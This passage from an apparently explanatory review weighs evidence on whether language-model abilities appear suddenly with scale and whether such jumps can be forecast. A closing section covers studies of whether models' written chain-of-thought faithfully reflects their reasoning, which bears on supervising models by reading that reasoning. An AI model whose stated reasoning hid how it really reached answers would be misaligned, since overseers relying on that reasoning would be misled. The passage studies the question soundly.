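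Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a stronger claim but have weaker evidence for it. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter network to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, the average length of its correctly spelled words began to rise sharply, from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

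They also divided the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for rare, independent events and lower for more regular ones. It started near 1 and fell for correct words, but started low and rose towards 1 for incorrect words. Hong and Hong take this reversal as a sign that the network had reorganised.

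Most of the reversal follows from simple arithmetic. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the ratio for incorrect words rises with q. The two measures also aren't independent evidence, because the counts of correct and incorrect words in each window always add up to 21.

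Hong and Hong present their statistics as an answer to the critics because the statistics are continuous. But they first mark each word as correct or incorrect by exact match, which requires every character to be right. Smooth progress on single characters could therefore make correct words appear quickly, so the study doesn't refute the mirage account. It also follows only one model size through training, so it can't show what happens as models grow. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they haven't tested other sizes or datasets.

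Two overviews from 2026 disagree about the wider dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* repeats the critics' account, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and that researchers still don't know which jumps reflect real changes inside a model. The second view fits the experiments better, since the MMLU threshold still appeared under several continuous metrics.

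### From small models to frontier ones

Du and colleagues' experiment was substantial by the standards of 2022. Their largest model took more training compute than GPT-3, and they tested it on one of the disputed benchmarks. Their result is good evidence that the scoring rule alone did not produce the MMLU jump in the older model families.

This evidence is much weaker for today's largest models. A threshold at one level of loss doesn't imply another at a lower level, and Du and colleagues warn that larger scales may bring no new tipping points. The toy networks are even further removed from frontier models. Experiments on them prove that a network can need a minimum size to learn a skill, and that two otherwise identical runs can end very differently, but they can't show which skills in a frontier model behave this way, or at what size.

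The seed experiments are relevant to how much a developer can learn from testing a small model. Suppose 10% of training runs at some size would produce a dangerous ability. A developer who trains one model of that size has a 90% chance of not seeing it, and would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

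## Whether a jump can be forecast from smaller models

If jumps come from the scoring rule, researchers should be able to measure something in small models that changes smoothly with scale and use it to predict the scores of large ones. Wei objected in May 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that this works for exact match. OpenAI had already published one partial success, and several other teams have tried since.

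A forecast, in which researchers commit to a number before anyone has tested the large model on the task, is stronger evidence than a fit made afterward. In a later fit, researchers set aside the large model's known score, fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and check how close the curve comes. This is weaker evidence because they can try several formulas, tasks and cutoffs and report the combination that works.

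### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast came from a developer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted two things about GPT-4 from much smaller models that it had trained in the same way. One was the loss on OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, researchers fitted this curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute:

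L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

The other prediction is more relevant here because it concerns a task. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, roughly follows a power law:

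−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. This is close to the critics' formula, because if every token has to be right, the negative log of the pass rate is the sum of the token losses.

OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before GPT-4's training ended, it registered predictions based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

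This is a real forecast over a factor of 1,000 in compute, on a task where answers either work or don't. But OpenAI could only use problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Some of these may have looked impossible for small models on an ordinary test with one attempt per problem. The forecast doesn't cover the 15 excluded problems, which are the ones most like the abilities in dispute.

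An exact prediction of the average log pass rate would also leave some uncertainty about the average pass rate, which is the score people usually quote. For example, a model that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an average pass rate of 50%. A model that solves both 30% of the time has the same average log pass rate, but its average pass rate is 30%.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the model has to use a bet's expected value to judge whether it was worth taking. In the solved examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The test question then describes a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds, such as a winning gamble that had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5. A model that judges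 by the outcome will wrongly say the bet was worth taking.

Among OpenAI's smaller models, the larger ones did worse at this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

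### Sampling until a rare success

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) attempted a similar prediction and explained their method in full. They agreed with the critics that low-resolution tests hide progress in small models, but not that changing the metric solves the problem, because a smooth substitute doesn't explain why the exact-match score suddenly rises. So they kept the right-or-wrong score and measured it much more finely.

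Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, repeats a question until the model has answered it correctly r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000, if the model still hadn't reached r correct answers. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test, but PassUntil can detect its ability.

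The estimates are rough, especially when r is 1. If the true pass rate is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000, because a lucky success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Waiting for a second success (r = 2) lowers the average to about 2 in 1,000. With r = 1, the relative bias grows as the pass rate falls, so the smallest models' pass rates are overestimated the most.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mix of code and other text. They used the models up to 1.5 billion to predict the largest, assuming that the pass rate depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

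pass rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

This has the same form as the critics' formula. One version of the method fits a single curve to the whole test. The other fits a curve to each question and averages the results. It also uses the loss on the correct answer when a question is too hard for small models to pass. The table compares both versions' predictions with the 2.4-billion-parameter model's actual pass rate. Emoji Movie, which asks which film a string of emojis depicts, is a BIG-Bench task that researchers had cited as emergent.

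| Test | Training text | Actual | One curve per test | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.99% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval | mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding | mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie | mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

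The 0.05% error given in the paper's abstract is the smallest of the four. The others are still respectable, given how low the pass rates are. But the largest model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, or about 2.6 times the compute. It also passes at most 6% of the time, so the predictions cover only the start of the curve, before it steepens. Hu and colleagues write that they made the HumanEval prediction before training started, but they published it together with the result, so readers can't confirm this.

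Hu and colleagues also found tasks that their formula doesn't fit. In a group of eight BIG-Bench tasks, models must work out deliberately unnatural patterns from a few examples. On five of them, the pass rate rose faster with model size than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. A forecast from the formula would have been too low for these five, and they fitted a more flexible curve only after seeing the results. On the other three, the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts.

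The number of steps in a task, a popular explanation for sudden jumps, can't explain this acceleration. If success on each step follows the formula but some steps improve faster than others, the easy steps soon stop mattering and the hardest ones limit overall success, so growth slows relative to the formula. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that one which improves faster with size becomes dominant in larger models. They concede that they tested this only superficially, and each task had just 20 questions.

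PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Those lucky guesses hide the small improvements the method is meant to detect.

### Predicting one test from others

Outsiders rarely have a long series of models that differ only in size, but they can download many unrelated ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used 77 public models from 21 families. Some families perform much better than others for the same training compute, so the points would scatter widely on a graph of score against compute, and Ruan and colleagues needed a different horizontal axis.

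They built one from the models' scores on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and the maths word problems of GSM8K. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. A single weighted average of the scores captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages captured about 97%. Ruan and colleagues used these three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, to predict the score on another task:

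score ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and the other symbols are fitted constants.

They first tested the formula retrospectively, fitting it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and then predicting the performance of 30 larger ones. The tasks included four that the 2022 paper had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were much better than those from compute alone. With so many models plotted, performance followed a steep but smooth S-shaped curve. This supports the critics' point that a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump when only a few models are plotted.

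The arithmetic tests show how much a fit made after the results are known depends on the researchers' choices. With the usual compute cutoff, many of the smaller models were already near perfect, which made prediction trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore cut the cutoff to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks they predicted from. Both changes made the test harder, but they could make them only because they already knew the results.

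They then made a proper forecast, publishing their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checking them in September on 20 models released in between, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions were accurate for these models too. This is strong evidence that outsiders can predict scores on tasks from the original dispute.

However, the formula needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so a developer can't use it alone to forecast a jump before training the model. Within each model family, the main ability measure rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. A developer could therefore extrapolate that measure first and then apply the formula, but the forecast for the 20 new models didn't test this extra step. The method could still save time after training, because a few quick tests would suggest which slower ones to run.

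Ruan and colleagues also used only weaker models to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger ones on GSM8K. Wei had cited this kind of prompting as an ability that appears only at scale. Ruan's team had less data for predicting how well models act as agents, carrying out tasks over many rounds. They held out the best models to test their predictions on two agent benchmarks, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but one or two models are too few to show how reliable the method is.

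### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

These methods work best when at least some of the smaller models show some ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* addresses the harder case, in which every available model performs at chance. In it, four Berkeley researchers tried to predict the pre-training loss at which models would start to do better than chance.

They used the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task, by training it further on solved examples, lets weaker models rise above chance. With more examples, the threshold moves to weaker models still. The researchers described each curve with a flat line followed by a straight slope:

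score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pre-training loss, B is the score at chance, A is the steepness of the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then modelled how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants. Suppose models start to score above chance at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, at 2.1 after 1,000 and at 2.0 after 100. Extending the trend gives a threshold of about 1.9 for a model given ten examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

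The researchers fitted this law to checkpoints of the openly available 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA and compared its predictions with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They used four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss.

To find out how early the method would have worked, they removed the more advanced checkpoints step by step. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* reports the following leads, which compare the compute of the first model past the threshold with that of the most advanced model the prediction needed:

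| Benchmark | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These leads are short, since developers often make each model in a family several times larger than the last. The method would give warning of a jump about one model ahead at best. The GSM8K figure is also the earliest success, and a later attempt with more checkpoints narrowly failed. The standard for success was loose too, since it allowed errors of up to 0.1 in loss. In the paper's example with Llama 2, a gap of 0.15 in loss corresponds to 4.6 times as many parameters, so an error of 0.1 could be as large as the lead. Many of the errors were much smaller.

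All four results were fitted after the larger models already existed. The Llama 2 example is a forecast, but nobody has been able to check it. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. The researchers predicted that models trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 falls within this range, but Meta trained it on different data, so its score can't confirm or refute the forecast.

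The researchers contrast their fourfold lead with OpenAI's factor of 1,000, and note that OpenAI was predicting tasks on which small models already had some success. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there. The method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, which could include the autonomous work that people worry about most.

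### Why wrong answers spoil the forecast

In a June 2024 follow-up to the mirage paper, Schaeffer, his two original co-authors and six other colleagues asked why scores on multiple-choice tests are so hard to predict when the loss is so regular. They traced a single question through each stage of the scoring.

The calculation starts with the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the correct option's probability), converts it to a probability, divides that by the total probability of all the listed options, and ends with a score of 1 or 0.

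The first two quantities depend only on the correct option, while the share and the final score also depend on the wrong options. In the hypothetical example below, four models of increasing size answer a question with three options.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Third option | Correct option's share | Score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 33% | 0 | 0.72 |
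| 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 32% | 0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 31% | 0 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 53% | 1 | 0.39 |

From the first model to the third, the probability of the correct option rises tenfold. Accuracy stays at zero because the probability of the strongest wrong option rises even faster. This can easily happen when a model learns that one of the listed options is likely to come next before it learns which one is right. The Brier score, where lower is better, gets slightly worse over the same three models. Somebody who tracked only the correct option's probability would see steady progress but couldn't predict from it when accuracy would change.

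On real benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of a wrong one varies by several orders of magnitude. If the correct option has more than 50% of the probability, the model must score 1 on that question. Below 50%, the correct option's share is a very weak predictor of the score.

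To measure how much predictability was lost, the researchers correlated the models' results on each question with training compute. The correlation usually weakened as they moved from log-likelihood to accuracy, with each of the three standard correlation measures they used. The important drop, including the one on ARC Challenge, came when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options.

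The measure itself causes part of the further drop at the last stage. Suppose eight models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute, answer a question, and only the largest gets it right. The correlation between score and log compute is only 0.58, even though the models never get worse. So a weak correlation with accuracy doesn't prove that performance on a question is unpredictable. This objection doesn't apply to the earlier drop, where both quantities are continuous.

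These fluctuations don't necessarily cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose the correct option has a 40% share on each of two questions. On the first, the two wrong options have 30% each, so the model scores 1. On the second, one wrong option has the remaining 60%, so the model scores 0. The wrong options average 30% on both questions, so a forecaster who knew only the averages couldn't predict the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

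The follow-up qualifies the 2023 paper, which recommended continuous metrics for forecasting and used the Brier score to remove LaMDA's jumps. It confirms that a flat accuracy curve can hide steady progress on the correct answer. But that progress doesn't predict the Brier score either, because the score also depends on the wrong options. The smoother curves in the 2023 paper are therefore not enough for a forecast.

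The same problem may affect written answers. If a tester always takes the model's most probable token, the model gets a token right only when the right token is more probable than every wrong one. The formula p^L uses the probability of the right token but leaves out those of the wrong ones. The researchers studied only multiple-choice tests and left written answers to later work. They also used the results of whole model families and made no predictions about held-out models, so they identified a problem for forecasting but did not test a solution.

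### How well forecasts do now

The predictions differ in how far they reach, who made them and whether anyone could have adjusted them afterwards.

| Prediction | Made by | Forecast or later fit | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval (OpenAI) | developer | registered forecast | 1,000 times the compute |
| 2.4-billion-parameter model (Hu and colleagues) | researchers who trained the models | reported as a forecast on HumanEval, no public record | about 2.6 times the compute |
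| 30 larger public models (Ruan and colleagues) | outsiders | later fit | needs the model's other scores |
| 20 newer public models (Ruan and colleagues) | outsiders | published forecast | needs the model's other scores |
| Thresholds on four benchmarks (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*) | outsiders | later fit | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Llama 2 on APPS (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*) | outsiders | forecast, unchecked | 4.6 times the parameters |

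The only long-range forecast came from a developer with its own series of small models, and the forecast excluded the hardest problems. No forecast that anyone has checked predicted when an ability would first appear in a large model that did not yet exist.

These are also the cases that researchers chose to publish. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at how often performance on a task follows a predictable curve at all. They went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks, whose authors had proposed this relationship between score and loss:

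score = a · exp(c · loss) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed the curve closely. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy, showed no trend, or rose abruptly.

Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves after all the results were in, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. It also doesn't mean that the other 61% of tasks are emergent, because a sudden rise is only one of the five irregular patterns. Some of the irregular tasks might look regular with a wider range of models. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that shared ten tasks, including BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a trend appeared in the other, which covered a wider range.

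Three of the ten shared tasks behaved differently in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options, which should matter if wrong options affect predictability. So a developer who finds a clean curve with one version of a test can't assume it will hold for another.

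Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured loss on computer code. They caution that their results describe current practice and that better techniques may make such forecasts more reliable.

 

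*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that a careful choice of metric removes only some of the irregularity. It also cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that models with the same pre-training loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens. This holds only if the training data is the same. A developer who changes the data for the next model can still forecast its loss, but can't rely on the old relationship between loss and abilities.

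## What outsiders could check and what only the developers could

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding scores because it had trained a series of smaller models. The Stanford critics had trained none of the language models they wrote about, so they could test only what each developer had made public.

### What each check requires

A researcher needs the model's written answers to rescore them by token edit distance, and the probability the model assigned to each option to compute a Brier score. Researchers have to test a model on more questions to find out whether its true accuracy is zero when its score is zero. Plotting performance against scale requires several models of known size, preferably trained in a similar way. Published scores are enough for such a plot, but only under the metrics the developer chose to report.

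The table below shows what outsiders had in early 2023.

| Family | Public material | What outsiders could do | What only the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | queries to four of the eight sizes | rescore answers, add questions, read probabilities | test the other four sizes |
| LaMDA | saved outputs for BIG-Bench tasks | rescore answers, compute the Brier score | add questions or other benchmarks |
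| PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla | published scores | look for patterns across tasks and metrics | rescore answers, compute the Brier score, add questions |

Most of the 2022 evidence came from models that outsiders couldn't query. Wei and colleagues' summary table lists nine few-shot results besides those from BIG-Bench, of which four are for GPT-3, three for Gopher, and one each for Chinchilla and PaLM. It also lists 13 prompting and training techniques, and the evidence for nine of them comes from LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher or a model at Anthropic. The evidence for most of the BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list also comes from PaLM.

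Outsiders couldn't check whether Gopher's ability on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, emerged suddenly as the model grew. The test's creators chose questions to trip up GPT-3, and no size of GPT-3 beats chance. The smaller Gopher models don't either, but the 280-billion-parameter version scores more than 20% above chance. If the critics are right about multiple-choice tests, the smaller Gopher models may already have been shifting probability toward the true answers. DeepMind's researchers could have checked this, but outsiders couldn't because they had only the finished graph.

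Schaeffer and colleagues end their discussion by warning that science can suffer when developers keep models and outputs private. But their formula starts from the loss on the correct answer, and they report no measurements of this loss for GPT-3, though they could probably have made them. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open language models, calculated perplexity for OpenAI's models through the company's API, the interface that lets outside programs query them. Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed text. The same method would have shown directly whether the loss on correct sums fell steadily from one model size to the next.

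Outsiders could also have examined GPT-3's jump on MMLU by running the questions on the 6.7- and 175-billion-parameter models and comparing the probabilities each assigned to the four options. That would have tested the critics' account of multiple-choice scores on one of the best-known examples.

### Which GPT-3 models the critics queried

The critics couldn't be certain which models they were testing. OpenAI offered four base models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, but according to EleutherAI, it had not officially stated their sizes. EleutherAI inferred the sizes by running the models on standard tests and comparing the results with the scores OpenAI had published for each size of GPT-3. For example, Curie had a perplexity of 4.00 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, which matched the published figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The figure for the 13-billion-parameter model was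 3.56.

EleutherAI matched the four names to 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, but cautioned that this wasn't "ironclad evidence". Schaeffer and colleagues list the same sizes as fact without giving a source.

One user disputed this matching in *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, and put Curie at 13 billion parameters, Babbage at 6.7 billion and Ada at 2.7 billion. If that were right, the critics would have tested the size at which GPT-3 first beat chance on BIG-Bench arithmetic. But Babbage's perplexity was 5.58, close to the published 5.44 for 1.3 billion parameters and far from the 4.00 for 6.7 billion, so EleutherAI's matching is much more plausible.

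It's harder to tell which versions of these models the critics used, because they refer to the "InstructGPT/GPT-3 family" without naming versions. When OpenAI later announced that it would retire the models, its list included one instruction-following version each of Ada and Babbage, two of Curie and four of Davinci. The 2020 arithmetic results came from GPT-3 before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions.

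If the critics combined a late version of Davinci with early versions of the smaller models, the last step in each curve reflects different training as well as greater size. That would make the shape of each curve harder to interpret, but it wouldn't affect their comparison of metrics, because both curves come from the same answers. It would also mean that they may not have tested the models on which the original claim was based.

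### Ties between the two camps

The critics were outsiders mainly in that they had not developed the models, since they worked in the same field. Nine of the 2022 paper's 16 authors worked at Google Research, three at DeepMind, three at Stanford and one at the University of North Carolina, so Stanford researchers were on both sides of the dispute. Because the 2022 paper was mostly a survey of published results, readers could examine much of the same evidence its authors had used.

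In the NeurIPS version of their critique, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge partial funding from Google, US government agencies and the Sloan Foundation. They also thank Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the three Stanford researchers who co-wrote the 2022 paper, for discussing their findings and giving feedback. Their May 2023 preprint has no acknowledgements, so its readers couldn't see these ties.

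Hashimoto later co-wrote the 2024 study that predicted public models' scores from their results on other benchmarks. The study found smooth curves on four tasks that he had helped label emergent.

The funding is not much of a reason to distrust the critics, whose conclusion went against a paper led by Google researchers. Readers can check the mathematics and the published scores themselves, even if an AI company might welcome the finding that dangerous abilities are less likely to appear without warning. Neither the funding nor the contact with Hashimoto got the critics access to PaLM.

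### Repeating the study in 2026

Outsiders can no longer repeat the GPT-3 experiment. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the four base models and their instruction-following versions from its API on 4 January 2024. Microsoft retired the base models from its Azure cloud service on 14 June 2024.

OpenAI replaced the four base models with only two, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which is too few for a useful curve. It is now withdrawing these too, and its *Deprecation notice* also lists their fine-tuned versions. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an unofficial list, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both base models. OpenAI defines a shutdown as when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API.

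Anyone who saved the old models' answers can still rescore them, but can't ask the models new questions. Publishing raw outputs as well as scores therefore helps. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning in open models, published its code, prompts, raw outputs and classified results online, so others can apply a new metric to the same answers without running the models again.

If a current closed model's API returns only text, someone repeating the study could still estimate the option probabilities by asking each question many times. With 100 attempts at a question with four options, sampling error raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.01. The loss is harder to estimate this way, because an option with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 attempts. Both estimates also depend on the API drawing answers according to the model's own probabilities.

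However, outsiders can't learn a model's size by questioning it repeatedly. EleutherAI could work out the sizes of OpenAI's models only because OpenAI had published scores for every size of GPT-3. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4. Without knowing a model's size or training compute, an outsider can measure its score but can't plot that score against scale.

Open model families avoid most of these problems. *Pythia* (2023) introduced models in eight sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. The data and intermediate checkpoints are public, and there is a second version of the set trained on data without duplicates. Outsiders who download the models can read every probability, add as many questions as they like and follow the loss through training, and no company can withdraw their copies.

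A study of arithmetic in the Pythia models could avoid the unknown model versions and the 26-fold gap in size that weakened the GPT-3 experiment. But the Pythia models are too weak for some of the disputed tasks. Du and colleagues found that even the largest one scores at chance on MMLU, so outsiders can't use these models to test whether a different metric removes the jump in MMLU scores.

### A similar dispute about reasoning

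Limited access also affected a dispute about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. One way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes before its answer. This helps only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. All but one of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they used the company's own models.

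The researchers first altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. In some tests they cut the reasoning short, and in others they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. They took an unchanged final answer as a sign that the model hadn't needed the reasoning to reach it. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

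Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so extra computing time alone didn't seem to explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the exact wording didn't encode extra information that helped the model answer.

Running all these tests on every model size would have taken too much computing power, so Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure to compare sizes:

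unfaithfulness = share of questions with the same answer with and without written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues applied the test to models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other size, so unfaithfulness fell and then rose as models grew. They concluded that models seem to reason faithfully about a task only at a certain level of capability on it, and not above that level.

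They justified the simpler measure by noting that it predicts the results of the tampering tests, such as how the benchmarks rank. But that ranking came from a single model size. A measure that ranks tasks correctly for one model may still mislead researchers comparing models of different sizes.

### How accuracy affects the measure

A very accurate model will score as unfaithful on this measure almost regardless of how it reasons. If it answers 96% of questions correctly with reasoning and 96% without, it must give the same correct answer both times on at least 92% of them. The table applies this calculation to the accuracies Lanham and colleagues report for the 175-billion-parameter model.

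| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Lowest possible share of matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28% | 43% | 0% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 39% |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 66% |
| ARC Easy | 96% | 96% | 92% |

As models become more accurate, the lowest possible score rises. Lanham and colleagues would reply that a model which gets the right answer anyway doesn't depend on its written reasoning. That is a fair point about dependence, but a person who can guess a sum correctly may still show their working honestly. Lanham and colleagues also write that reasoning can be faithful even if the model had already settled on its answer.

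A weak model that answers A to every question also gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) tried to correct for this kind of bias in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*.

The researchers wanted to include Anthropic's models but could not. The API offered Claude in only one size, and they couldn't be sure that it was any of the models in the 2023 study. They would also have needed to intervene while the model was writing to insert the prompt that extracts its answer. So they assumed that the original results were valid and looked for the same pattern in other models.

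Bentham and colleagues tested three families of open models on the same eight benchmarks, using up to 500 questions from each benchmark. The first was Llama 2, in three sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The second was a set of Pythia models trained on human preferences, in six sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion. The third was Google's FLAN-T5, in five sizes up to 11.3 billion, along with the related 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2.

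On the original measure, unfaithfulness showed a similar fall and rise with model size in Pythia, but the rise began at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In Llama 2, unfaithfulness rose from the smallest model upward. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend on its own. The 13-billion-parameter turning point therefore doesn't hold for language models in general.

They then shuffled the answer options, asked each question again without reasoning, and counted how often the model chose the same letter as before. Their corrected measure is:

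normalised unfaithfulness = share of matching answers with and without reasoning / share of matching letters after shuffling

After this correction, Pythia's curve was much flatter, but Llama 2's still rose. The flattening suggests that the small models had looked unfaithful mainly because they favoured certain letters.

The corrected measure was also closely related to accuracy. A straight line through the results explained 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction. This led Bentham and colleagues to doubt that the measure is very informative about faithfulness.

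Part of that relationship comes from the correction itself. Suppose a model knows some of the answers on a four-option multiple-choice test and picks A whenever it doesn't know. Its answers are the same with and without reasoning, so the original measure is always 100%. When someone shuffles the options, the model picks the same letter as before on a quarter of the questions it knows and on all the questions it doesn't know.

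| Share of answers the model knows | Original measure | Matching letters after shuffling | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 100% | 62.5% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 100% | 32.5% | 3.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 25% | 4.0 |

The corrected measure rises with knowledge even though the model's reasoning has not changed. Dividing by a share cannot lower a score, so small models look better only by comparison with larger ones, whose scores rise more. The strong correlation supports the warning against using the corrected measure, but it is weaker evidence that the original measure was really measuring accuracy.

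### What carries over to the original models

The critics of emergence could query versions of GPT-3, but Bentham and colleagues had to switch to models other than Anthropic's. They could show that letter bias can make small models look unfaithful, but not that it had this effect on Anthropic's. They acknowledge that Anthropic's small models may not have had this bias. Anthropic could check for it by shuffling the answer options and asking the questions again.

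Lanham and colleagues offer another explanation for the small models' results. Models below 13 billion parameters may not have been capable enough to use written reasoning, since it gave them little or no gain in accuracy.

Their addition experiment avoids letter bias because the models had to write out a number. Each problem had 2 to 16 numbers to add, each with two or three digits. Answers with and without reasoning matched more often in larger models and on easier problems, though high accuracy could still explain both trends. When Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 2, using 2,000 problems per setting, the 13-billion-parameter model looked the most faithful on both two- and three-digit problems. With only three model sizes, they couldn't tell whether the turning point depends on difficulty.

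The best-supported claim is therefore only that larger models, in Anthropic's series above 13 billion parameters and in Llama 2, more often gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. That does not establish whether their reasoning was less faithful. Anyone can check whether a sum is right, but Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how a model actually reached its answer. Even full access to Anthropic's outputs would not solve that problem.

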